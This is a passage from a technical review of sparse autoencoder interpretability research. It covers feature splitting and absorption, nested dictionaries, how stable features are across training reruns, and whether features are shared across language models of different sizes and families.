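Peng and colleagues explain this with an example about pets. If the dictionary has room for only one feature, the best choice covers all pets. With room for two, the best pair is one for "pet and dog" and one for "pet and cat", which leaves no feature that fires on every pet. With room for three, it can have separate features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". They call the mixed features "molecules" and find other examples in their narrower dictionaries. One feature at a width of 4,096 mixes mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. At a width of 131,072, these have separate features.

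The return of the "a" feature may not be due to width, because the team also raised the number of active features (L0) from 32 in the narrowest dictionaries to 128 in the widest. When they allowed 128 active features in the narrower dictionaries too, the general feature no longer disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mostly come from allowing too few active features. If so, widening a dictionary without raising L0 might not bring a lost feature back. Their conclusion also fits the higher rates of absorption that Chanin and colleagues found at low L0.

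### Do these results carry over to language models?

Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on residual streams. An embedding model summarizes a whole text in one vector and is trained to give similar texts similar vectors. A residual stream has a separate vector for each token, which has to carry information about spelling, grammar and the next token as well as the topic. The theorems apply to both kinds of model, but their assumptions may fit one better than the other. For example, absorption and merging are favored when features appear in fixed proportions. In an early layer of a language model, a word's spelling and meaning may nearly always appear in the same proportions, because the word starts from the same embedding each time.

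The figure of about 70 percent also comes from quite narrow dictionaries. The two embedding models have 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions, so a dictionary of 4,096 features has only about one feature per dimension. The narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have about seven. The persistent features tend to be the common ones, so the result shows little about the rare concepts that researchers build very wide dictionaries to find. Researchers could use the first Gemma Scope suite to run the same test on a language model.

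The two sides' experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Leask and colleagues found that features break down into simpler ones in a fairly wide GPT-2 dictionary, with 49,152 features but an L0 of only 42. The atomic theory predicts this for a dictionary with too few active features. A better test would decompose dictionaries that are at least as wide but have a higher L0. If the features still broke down into the same simple parts, that would count against the atomic theory. If they stopped breaking down, the earlier result would reflect the sparsity setting more than the subject model.

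Peng and colleagues make a similar prediction about Claude 3 Sonnet. They attribute its clusters of similar directions, such as the San Francisco features, to a sparsity penalty that is too strong. In their Gemini dictionaries, the median cosine between features for words beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at a width of 131,072. The wider dictionary also had more features active. If they are right, training the Claude dictionaries with a weaker penalty should make the San Francisco features point in more distinct directions.

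### Do nested dictionaries reduce splitting and absorption?

Nested dictionaries reduce both problems without eliminating them. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known design, and Gemma Scope 2 uses a version of it.

The example of "short" shows why absorption is discouraged when the first part of a dictionary must reconstruct the activation by itself. Suppose the first part has a feature for "starts with S" but no room for one for "short". The squared error of its reconstruction is 1 if the S feature fires on "short", because only w is missing, and 2 if it doesn't, because both s and w are missing. The reconstruction loss therefore favors firing the S feature, and a later feature can add w by itself. This protects a general feature only if it belongs to an earlier part of the dictionary than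 the specific one, so the result depends on where the experimenter puts the boundaries.

On artificial data with a known hierarchy, Bussmann and colleagues found that a standard autoencoder's general features stopped firing when specific ones fired, while the Matryoshka version's general features stayed active. They also found this effect, called absorption, in standard autoencoders for a small model trained on children's stories. In the autoencoder with 300 features, one feature fired on words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the one with 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature.

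At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionaries had much less absorption and slightly worse reconstruction than the other designs. They also seemed to merge fewer concepts, which the team judged by how similar the decoder directions were. For example, "blue square" and "blue circle" features share a color and would have a cosine of about 0.5, while separate features for the color and the shapes would have cosines near zero. As width increased, Matryoshka dictionaries often kept or improved their performance on practical tasks where other designs got worse.

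*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder by assigning specific features to more general parent features and letting each one fire only when its parent does. In dictionaries of about 24,000 features for GPT-2 small, both Tree and Matryoshka designs had less splitting and absorption than TopK at every sparsity level tested. Tree also reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka or TopK. A fourth design, Matching Pursuit, had the best reconstruction but more splitting and absorption than TopK, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee less splitting.

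The Tree design's low absorption is partly built in, since a parent must be active whenever one of its assigned features fires. It matters more whether the parents make sense. Cao and colleagues show that two features can fire together without being a sensible pair. One feature for words about time was weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired, but the two had nothing else in common. They therefore also check whether the parent's direction helps reconstruct the specific concept. By this measure, their trees contain more sensible pairs than the other designs, though some pairs still fail. The dictionaries also have many dead features.

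Neither design shows that its hierarchy is the one the subject model uses. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* addresses the loss of general features, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. If the atomic theory is right, a dictionary without nesting would recover both general and specific concepts, given enough features and a high enough L0.

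### A return to neurons

Some researchers now propose studying neurons again, since a model has a fixed set of them and nobody has to choose a width. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on how one defines a single job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output and reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled. For example, one neuron responds to both a password-cracking tool and the Gospel writer, which are unrelated, but it promotes "John" in both contexts. Neurons may also become more specific as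 a model grows. When Cammarata trained an image model at sizes across a 300-fold range, the smaller versions had neurons for broad concepts such as cars, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

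## How many features recur when a dictionary is trained again?

Before researchers can say that two models have different features, they need to know how much two dictionaries trained on the same model differ. Suppose 55 percent of a small model's features have a match in a large model. If a second dictionary trained on the small model matched 95 percent of the first, most of the mismatch would come from differences between the models. If it matched only 60 percent, retraining alone could account for nearly all of the mismatch. Published sharing rates between reruns, meaning the proportion of features in one dictionary with a close match in another, run from almost zero to over 90 percent. Much of that range comes from how researchers train the dictionaries and count the matches.

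### Reruns on Pythia and Llama

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia 160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. They counted a feature as matched only if the encoder and decoder matchings agreed, and 42 percent of features met this condition. For a dictionary of 131,072 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, 30 percent did.

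Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One feature in the first Pythia run fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A language model given that description predicted where the feature fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the second run fired on characters inside longer, often non-English words, and the two had an alignment of only 0.10. Someone who trained only the second dictionary could easily have concluded that Pythia has no feature for these citations.

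The share of features without a match falls slowly as more dictionaries are trained. After nine runs, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight. The curve that best fits the decline levels off above zero.

### What counts as a match

Suppose half of a dictionary's features have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with their closest match in the other dictionary, and the other half have 0.65. The average similarity is 0.80, but the percentage of features that count as shared depends on the cutoff: 50 percent with a cutoff of 0.7 and 100 percent with a cutoff of 0.6.

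Average similarity can make the same dictionaries look more alike than the percentage of shared features does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) proposes an average similarity score and reports 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language-model activations. Many features can be unmatched even when the average is high, so a score of 0.80 does not necessarily indicate more agreement than 30 percent of features being shared. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), the average best cosine similarity between runs on Pythia 70M was 0.79, but only 64 percent of features had a match in both of the other two runs.

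A fixed cutoff can also be too strict for some dictionaries. When Lim and colleagues allowed 256 active features per token, only 1 to 4 percent of features matched at a cutoff of 0.7. The rate rose to between 13 and 15 percent when they set the cutoff just above the similarity expected by chance. Dictionaries with 64 or 128 active features per token still had much higher match rates, at 66 to 84 percent.

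The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbor matching matters much less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the sets of features matched by the two rules overlapped by 98 percent. For one group of GPT-2 features, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, got 70.0 percent with nearest-neighbor matching and 69.6 percent with one-to-one matching. Real dictionaries contain few near-duplicates, so two features seldom have the same nearest neighbor.

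The share of features that count as recurring depends on how many reruns a feature has to appear in. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75 percent chance of reappearing in any one other run. But only 52 percent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 percent.

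### Sparsity, width and data

Features recur more often in ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty than in TopK dictionaries. This may be partly because the ReLU dictionaries reconstruct less well, but the gap remains when reconstruction is nearly equal. In the GPT-2 experiments, 76 percent of features were stable in a ReLU dictionary that explained 85.6 percent of the variance, compared with 62 percent in a TopK dictionary that explained 86.2 percent. Delisle and Tan found that the ReLU sharing rate was 14 to 29 percentage points higher in all eight models they tested, at roughly 60 active features.

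They attribute the difference to TopK limiting how many features are active but not how strongly they activate. Take the activation (2, 0). One feature along (1, 0) can rebuild it with strength 2. Two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also rebuild it with strength 1.67 each, because their vertical parts cancel. If k is large enough to allow both features, TopK favors neither solution, so different runs can settle on different ones. An L1 penalty favors the single feature, because its strength is 2 while the pair's strengths sum to 3.33.

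A strong enough penalty can raise the sharing rate but make the dictionary worse. As Delisle and Tan increased the penalty on TopK dictionaries for Pythia 1.4B, the sharing rate rose from 62.5 to 92.8 percent, but the number of active features fell from 64 to 8 and the reconstruction error more than doubled.

Raising k in a TopK dictionary makes its features less likely to recur. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia 160M, and the GPT-2 reruns show the same pattern. Lim and colleagues found the steepest drop, from 64 percent of features recurring in all three runs at k = 64 to 56 percent at 128 and 3 percent at 256. Most features in the k = 256 dictionary were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16 percent recurred. These results seem to conflict with the atomic theory of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, which attributes poor features to too few being active. The theory could still be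 right if a k of 256 exceeds the number of concepts present on a typical token.

The effect of width is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that a smaller proportion of features recurred in wider dictionaries, but *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports changes in both directions. Widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the proportion of unstable features from 22 to 9 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6 to 47 percent at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

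Features also need more training data to stabilize than reconstruction does. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2 percent of features had a strict match in the reference. With 50 million, 29 percent did. Even with more data, some features remain unstable. The share of unstable features in GPT-2 leveled off at about 8 percent by 10 billion tokens.

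Most of these rates probably overstate how well fully independent runs would agree. Paulo and Belrose, Lim and colleagues and the GPT-2 team all kept the data order the same across runs, which Lim and colleagues think makes features easier to match. Paulo and Belrose learned from the makers of the first Gemma Scope suite that all its dictionaries started from the same random seed, so similarities between its dictionaries for neighboring layers may partly reflect the shared seed.

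### Shared subspaces and crowded directions

Two dictionaries can represent the same information without sharing any features. Suppose one run learns three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). The vectors in the second set are also perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is about 0.67, so the sharing rate at a cutoff of 0.7 is zero, although both sets span the same space.

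*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* argues that much of the disagreement between runs comes from dictionaries choosing different directions within the same subspace. In a test on artificial data with 32 dimensions, 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Retrained dictionaries found the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, a classifier trained to identify one run's unstable features from their directions worked nearly as well on other runs, so unstable features occupy similar regions from run to run.

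However, those regions are large. By the team's measure, the unstable features of GPT-2 spread over roughly 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. Two subspaces of that size overlap heavily by chance. Delisle and Tan did compare overlap with chance, for features partly aligned with the direction of greatest variance, and found it was greater than chance but far from complete. On a scale where 1 means identical subspaces, the overlap was 0.68 in GPT-2, against 0.59 by chance, and 0.27 in Pythia 6.9B, against 0.03.

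The unstable GPT-2 features mostly concern spelling. Typical explanations are "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and words ending in "-el", while stable features include one for the phrase "so as to" and one for words about peace and calmness. Unstable features also matter less to the model's predictions. Because they fire less often, the team deleted four of them for every stable feature, but deleting the stable ones still worsened the predictions much more.

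Lim and colleagues looked for signs in a single run that a feature is stable. The best sign was crowding, the average cosine between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Crowded features recurred more than isolated ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite because they thought every run would have to find the isolated features. When one stable and one unstable feature are ranked by crowding, the stable one ranks higher 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent when they are ranked by how often they fire.

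A feature with many near neighbors might seem stable only because the other run has many similar directions to match it with. The team checked this by comparing activations. Matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates were almost uncorrelated, so the matches seem genuine. If the result holds for larger models, clusters such as Claude 3 Sonnet's eleven San Francisco features may be more reproducible than features with no near neighbors.

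Combining crowding with five other single-run measures raised the figure from 82 to 87 percent. A classifier fitted on Pythia 70M worked almost as well on Pythia 410M as one fitted on 410M itself. Nobody has tested it on the largest models, where repeated training takes the most compute.

### Ten models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters

Delisle and Tan made the widest comparison by model size. They trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer of ten models, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, 64 active features and four features per dimension. They matched features by nearest decoder direction, with the usual cutoff of 0.7, and ranked them by importance, meaning how much the model's loss rises when a feature is deleted from the reconstruction.

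The rates cover only features that fired on more than about one token in a thousand. The last column shows the lowest possible rate across all features, which assumes that none of the rarer ones had a match.

| Subject model | Width | Features counted | Shared, all counted | Shared, 50 most important | Lowest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 2,048 | 98% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 46% |
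| GPT-2 small (124M) | 3,072 | 96% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 45% |
| Pythia 160M | 3,072 | 99% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 49% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8,192 | 80% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9,216 | 81% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 47% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 16,384 | 56% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14,336 | 36% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16,384 | 60% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14,336 | 67% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 39% |
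| Llama 3.1 70B | 32,768 | — | 56% | 38% | — |

The table doesn't establish whether features recur more or less often in larger models. The measured rates are 47 to 49 percent for the three models under 200 million parameters and 48 to 66 percent for the seven larger ones, but the larger models' rates leave out many more rare features, which are probably less likely to recur. If none of the omitted features recurred, the rates would fall with model size, to 17 to 40 percent for the models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The true rates lie somewhere between the two columns. The larger models also had wider dictionaries trained on the same 5 million tokens, which left fewer examples per feature.

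Results from other studies are mixed. Paulo and Belrose found much less sharing in Llama 3 8B than in smaller models, even with the number of features per dimension held constant. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the largest model, Gemma 2 2B, had a smaller share of unstable features than GPT-2 or Pythia 160M at every width and comparable depth, though at equal widths it has only a third as many features per dimension. Lim and colleagues used 16 features per dimension in both of their models and found that 64 percent of features recurred in Pythia 70M and 67 percent in Pythia 160M.

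Recurrence rates for the 50 most important features depend far more on model family than on size. They are 87 and 92 percent in the two Gemma models and at most 13 percent in five others. Delisle and Tan trace the low rates to a few enormous activation values, which dictionaries from different training runs reconstruct with different features. In GPT-2, these values occur mainly on the first token of a passage. When the team ignored that token while ranking features by importance, the rate for the top 50 rose from 5.5 to 70 percent without retraining.

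This is compatible with the finding that stable GPT-2 features matter more, because the exception applies only to features at the very top of the importance ranking. Among GPT-2's 300 most important features, 60 percent recur, a higher rate than for the whole dictionary. Random samples deleted from thousands of features would seldom include the few at the top.

Comparing only the most important features of each model could therefore yield almost no matches, even if the models had much in common. Delisle and Tan largely fixed this by removing the direction of greatest variance before training. In the models where important features had recurred less than the rest, the top-50 rate rose to between 73 and 99.5 percent. The rates for whole dictionaries changed much less, staying between 44 and 68 percent across the models, so most of the disagreement between reruns must have other causes.

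## Do models of different sizes share features?

Models of different sizes share many features, at least when one model is no more than about four times as large as the other. How much they share depends on what counts as sharing, and researchers use the word "universality" for three different claims. The weakest is that some features in one model have counterparts in another that fire on the same text. A stronger claim is that the matched features are also arranged similarly. For example, if the features for Monday and Tuesday point in similar directions in one model, their counterparts do so in the other. The strongest claim is that a single dictionary can serve several models.

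### Counterparts in two one-layer models

Bricken and colleagues tested the weakest claim on their two one-layer transformers, which differed only in their random seed. For the 4,096 features in one model's dictionary, the median activation correlation with the best match in the other model was 0.72. The equivalent median for neurons was 0.46. Part of that gap may exist because each feature had 4,096 possible matches, while each neuron had 512.

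Features that fire together can still appear to affect the output differently. Two features fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and their activations have a correlation of 0.98. But the correlation between their effects on all possible next tokens is negative. Both strongly promote the period that follows "pone", and their effects differ only on tokens that were very unlikely anyway.

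The team therefore used a measure that ignores unlikely tokens. At each position, they multiplied the feature's activation by its effect on the score of the token that actually came next. If a feature's activation is 5 and each unit adds 2 to that token's score, the feature gets 10 for that position. By this measure, features that fired together usually helped predict the same tokens.

Features with poor matches may be missing from the other model, or the two dictionaries may have split the same features differently. Retraining the dictionary on one of the models would help distinguish between these explanations.

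Bricken and colleagues also noticed that many of their features resembled ones already reported. Their earlier work had found neurons for base64 and for words in capitals, and another researcher had found a detector for German text. Those reports cover more varied models, but the comparison relies on descriptions and on matches the team happened to notice. The two one-layer models were also the same size, so comparing them can't show whether models of different sizes share features.

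### From matched features to matched geometry

Lan and colleagues tested whether matched features are arranged similarly in models of different sizes. They paired each feature in the smaller model with its best match by activation in the larger one. They dropped pairs with a correlation below 0.1 and pairs that seemed unlikely to represent the same concept. From the remaining pairs, they made two lists of decoder directions, one per model, with matched features in the same order.

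Since cosine similarity doesn't work across models, they used two measures that don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures how well a linear map can relate the two lists. Let X and Y be matrices in which row i holds the two directions of pair i. SVCCA first reduces each matrix to the directions along which its rows vary most and discards the rest as noise. It then looks for weights a and b that make the columns Xa and Yb as correlated as possible:

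$$\max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\,Yb)$$

It repeats the search, each time for weights whose columns are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of the top correlations. A score of 1 means that rotating and stretching one arrangement can turn it into the other.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between features instead. It measures the distance between every pair of features in each model, then computes the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances. A high score means features that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

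These measures can disagree. Suppose four features lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one model, and their partners lie at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the other. Stretching the first axis turns one arrangement into the other, so SVCCA gives 1. But the features in each opposite pair are 2 apart in the first model, while in the second model one pair is 6 apart and the other is 2 apart. The rank correlation between the two models' six pairwise distances is 0.

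As a baseline, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that each feature had a random partner, then recalculated both scores. They called a result significant if fewer than 5 percent of shuffles scored as high as the real pairs.

### Scores by model and layer

Matched features scored far above random pairs at almost every combination of layers except those involving the first layer. Scores were highest between middle layers. The table gives some of the results. Layers are counted from zero, and a dash means no exact figure is available.

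| Models | Layers | SVCCA | SVCCA, random pairs | RSA | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 2 and 3 | 0.35 | — | — | 10–30% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 11 and 21 | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 | 10–30% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 0.30 | — | — | 7% |
| Gemma 1 2B and its chat version | 12 and 12 | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 | About 50% |

The two Llama models are the same size and closely related, yet their score is less than half that of the two Gemma 2 models. The Llama features come from a later layer, where scores are generally lower, and their dictionaries differ in width and design. Such differences can outweigh a difference in model size.

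*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to Gemma 2 2B and 9B. SVCCA peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, and RSA reached 0.22. Early layers had an SVCCA of around 0.35, and random pairs never exceeded 0.034. This agrees closely with the earlier result for the same two models, but because the method is also the same, it is more a check on the calculation than independent evidence.

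The results also show that features in the two models can fire on much the same tokens without being arranged very similarly. Before filtering, the highest average correlation between paired features' activations, 0.70, came from layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger one, both near the end of their models. But SVCCA, which compares the features' geometry, averaged only 0.37 for layer 39.

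Both teams also compared groups of features for particular topics, which they found by searching for keywords among the tokens that activated each feature most. Between layer 3 of Pythia 70M and layer 5 of Pythia 160M, Lan and colleagues found an SVCCA of 0.83 for emotions, 0.72 for countries and 0.50 for people, compared with 0.15 or less for shuffled pairs. These groups are small, with only 24 pairs for emotions, and the keywords identify topics only roughly. For example, "free" was among the most common emotion keywords, though it often has nothing to do with emotion. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, the similarity for countries did not differ significantly from chance.

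When Son and colleagues merged topics, nature and people together scored 0.63, but countries and people together scored 0.03, below the 0.13 for shuffled pairs. They suggest that models rarely group countries with people during training. This explanation seems doubtful, since text often mentions countries and people together, and the two scores also come from different layers.

### What the filters remove

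The high scores apply to a minority of features. In Lan and colleagues' main comparisons, typically about 20 percent of pairs passed the filters. One filter removed any feature that had punctuation, a space, a line break or a special token among its five strongest activations. Another kept a pair only if its two features shared at least one word among their top five tokens.

Punctuation can produce false matches. Suppose one feature fires on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" because the sentence contains a name, and another fires on the exclamation mark in "that cat ate!" because the sentence is about eating. Both fire on exclamation marks, so they may correlate even though they represent different things.

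Removing features for periods and padding raised the SVCCA score between two dictionaries for the same one-layer model, trained on children's stories, from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing features for seven other tokens, chosen at random, left the score at 0.73, so the improvement doesn't come simply from having fewer feature pairs.

But the filter may also remove real features that summarize a sentence at its final punctuation mark. These could be among the more abstract features, which are the most likely to change with model size. The shared-word rule also tends to exclude abstract features, since it favors features tied to particular words. The surviving pairs are therefore better evidence that two models arrange word-like features similarly than that they share abstract concepts.

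A further filter removes many-to-one matches, in which several features have the same partner. If features for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday all match one feature for weekdays, three different directions are paired with one direction repeated three times, and no linear map can recover the three from the one. Removing such matches raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35 for the Pythia layers in the table. The effect was smaller in Gemma, where Son and colleagues found a peak of 0.69 with many-to-one matches and 0.73 without them. Removing these matches makes the geometry easier to compare, but it hides cases where one dictionary divides a concept more finely than the other.

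The text samples were also small, at 30,000 tokens for Pythia and 22,500 for Gemma. Results were similar with 90,000 tokens for the Pythia models, so the scores for common features are probably reliable. But samples of this size provide almost no information about the rare features that make up most of a wide dictionary.

It is also unclear how close a score of 0.70 comes to the best possible result. The score between two dictionaries trained on the same model should set that limit, but it was 0.94 for reruns of the children's story model and averaged only 0.376 between matching layers for reruns on Pythia 70M. The Pythia reruns used 100 million training tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public dictionaries in the main comparison, and very few feature pairs from the reruns passed the filters. Without reruns of the Gemma dictionaries, we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.70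 and 1 comes from differences between the models.

### Could similar text explain the similarity?

Dictionaries might match because the models process the same text, even if they have learned nothing in common. To check this, Lan and colleagues compared Pythia 70M with a copy whose weights were random except in the embeddings. SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, and only about 1 percent of pairs remained after filtering. They conclude that their method detects structure the models have learned.

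This evidence is weaker than it looks because the team used its own briefly trained dictionaries for this test, and with those, only 2 to 4 percent of pairs survived even between trained models. Comparing two untrained models would be more direct. Their features might well match by activation, since untrained models also yield features for single tokens. But the geometry should not match, because random embeddings place "Monday" no closer to "Tuesday" than to "Paris".

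Similar training text is harder to rule out as an explanation. The two Pythia models were trained on the same data. Models that predict text tend to give similar directions to words that appear in similar contexts, so two models trained on the same text should arrange many word features alike, whatever their sizes. This would still be a form of universality, but it would come from the data, and models trained on very different text might not share it. Neither team compared models deliberately trained on different text.

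The text used to train the dictionaries matters too. Lan and colleagues compared two dictionaries for the same model, Pythia 70M, one trained on the Pile and the other on RedPajama, and found almost no similarity at layers 2 and 4. The dictionaries also differed in training length and number of active features, so the text may not be the only cause. But the result shows that a low similarity score between two models doesn't necessarily mean the models differ.

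### Moving a dictionary through a linear map

If a linear map relates two models' features, it should be able to move a whole dictionary from one model to the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, using pairs of models from the same family. They trained one map to predict the large model's activation from the small model's activation on the same token, and another to do the reverse. They also added a loss term that encouraged the two maps to undo each other.

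To use the small model's dictionary on the large model, one maps the large model's activation down, applies the dictionary, and maps the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are linear apart from a constant offset, these three steps collapse into one new sparse autoencoder. If P↓ and P↑ are the matrices of the downward and upward maps, its weights are:

$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc}P_{\downarrow} \qquad W'_{dec} = P_{\uparrow}W_{dec}$$

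Each feature keeps its number after the transfer, so there is no need to match features between the models. The table compares the original dictionary on the small model ("before") with the transferred dictionary on the large model ("after"). The last column shows how much the large model's loss increases when its activations are mapped down and back up without any dictionary.

| Models | FVU before | FVU after | Added loss before | Added loss after | Added loss, maps only |
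|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The transferred dictionaries work better than random ones, but much worse than a dictionary trained on the large model would. Chen and colleagues explain part of this gap by noting that the transferred features can span only as many dimensions as the small model has, so in Gemma 2 9B they cover at most 2,304 of 3,584.

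The last column suggests that this limit explains little of the added loss in the two smaller pairs. For GPT-2, mapping down to the small model and back up passes through the same bottleneck but adds only 0.04 to the loss, while the transferred dictionary adds 0.96. This is possibly because the maps learn to carry some of the large model's information along directions the small model barely uses. The upward map could recover that information, but the dictionary would have few features for it.

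A transferred dictionary is still a useful starting point for training. On Pythia 160M, training that started from one reached about 90 percent explained variance with 30 to 50 percent less computation than training from scratch. This comparison includes the computation for the maps but not for the small model's dictionary.

The team also looked at which GPT-2 features transferred best. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change the meaning but keep the structure. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" became "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it fired on every version and semantic if it fired on only some. A feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, and one for food would be semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

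Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for increasingly specific meanings, while the features for basic language structure stay much the same. The result fits that idea but doesn't test it directly, because every transferred feature came from the smaller model. A direct test would require starting from the larger model's features and checking which ones the smaller model lacks.

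An experiment on the Gemma pair also found uneven transfer, though it used directions calculated from average activations instead of dictionary features. The team took a direction that makes Gemma 2 2B answer in a given language and mapped it to the 9B model. For German, the mapped direction worked on 83 percent of prompts, compared with 85 percent for the 9B model's own direction. For Greek, the figures were 4 and 87 percent. Directions for languages common in web text generally transferred better.

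### A common space for models of several families

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connected five models from different developers, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, to a common space of 3,072 dimensions. Each model has its own linear maps into and out of the space, and all five share two small nonlinear networks. They then trained one sparse autoencoder in this space for use with all five models.

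The study selected models in advance for compatibility by fitting a linear map from each candidate's activations to those of Llama 3.2 3B. It then checked how often the mapped activation was closest to Llama's activation for the same passage, out of 4,096 passages. The models it kept succeeded at least 90 percent of the time, and the ones it rejected succeeded at most 5 percent of the time. The successful results therefore describe models that already had a strong linear relationship, and the rejected models are evidence against a universal linear map between models.

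Mapping activations into the common space and back preserved about 99 percent of the variance for four of the five models, but only 77 percent for the largest, OLMo 2 7B. OLMo has 4,096 dimensions, while the common space has 3,072. Kim and colleagues had rescaled the activations so that every dimension had roughly equal variance, so keeping 3,072 dimensions would preserve about 75 percent of it. The size of the common space therefore accounts for almost all of the loss. Activations in their original scale might lose less, because their variance is usually concentrated in fewer dimensions.

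### Crosscoders between models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary from two models at once. Each feature has a single activation but two decoder directions, one for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use crosscoders to compare models with different architectures. It compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen3.

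If feature i has directions d_i^A and d_i^B, the relative lengths of these directions indicate how much each model uses it:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, and a value near 0 or 1 indicates a feature used almost entirely by one model. In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, even the 500 features most specific to Llama averaged only 0.89.

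Training favors shared features, so that result doesn't prove the two models share nearly everything. Suppose three concepts are equally strong, but one is present in both models and the other two are each present in only one. A feature for the shared concept reduces the reconstruction error in both models, while a feature for either of the others reduces it in only one. With a fixed number of active features, using one for the shared concept therefore reduces the total error more.

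To counter this bias, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5 percent of a dictionary of 131,072 features for concepts specific to one model. The reserved features can't contribute to the other model's reconstruction. In tests on artificial data, this design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but it usually also mislabeled more shared concepts as exclusive.

Both designs explained about 82 percent of the variance for Llama and Qwen. The researchers did not compare this with separate dictionaries for the two models, so any loss in explained variance from sharing a dictionary is unknown. The number of exclusive features also does not show how universal the features are, because the researchers set it before training.

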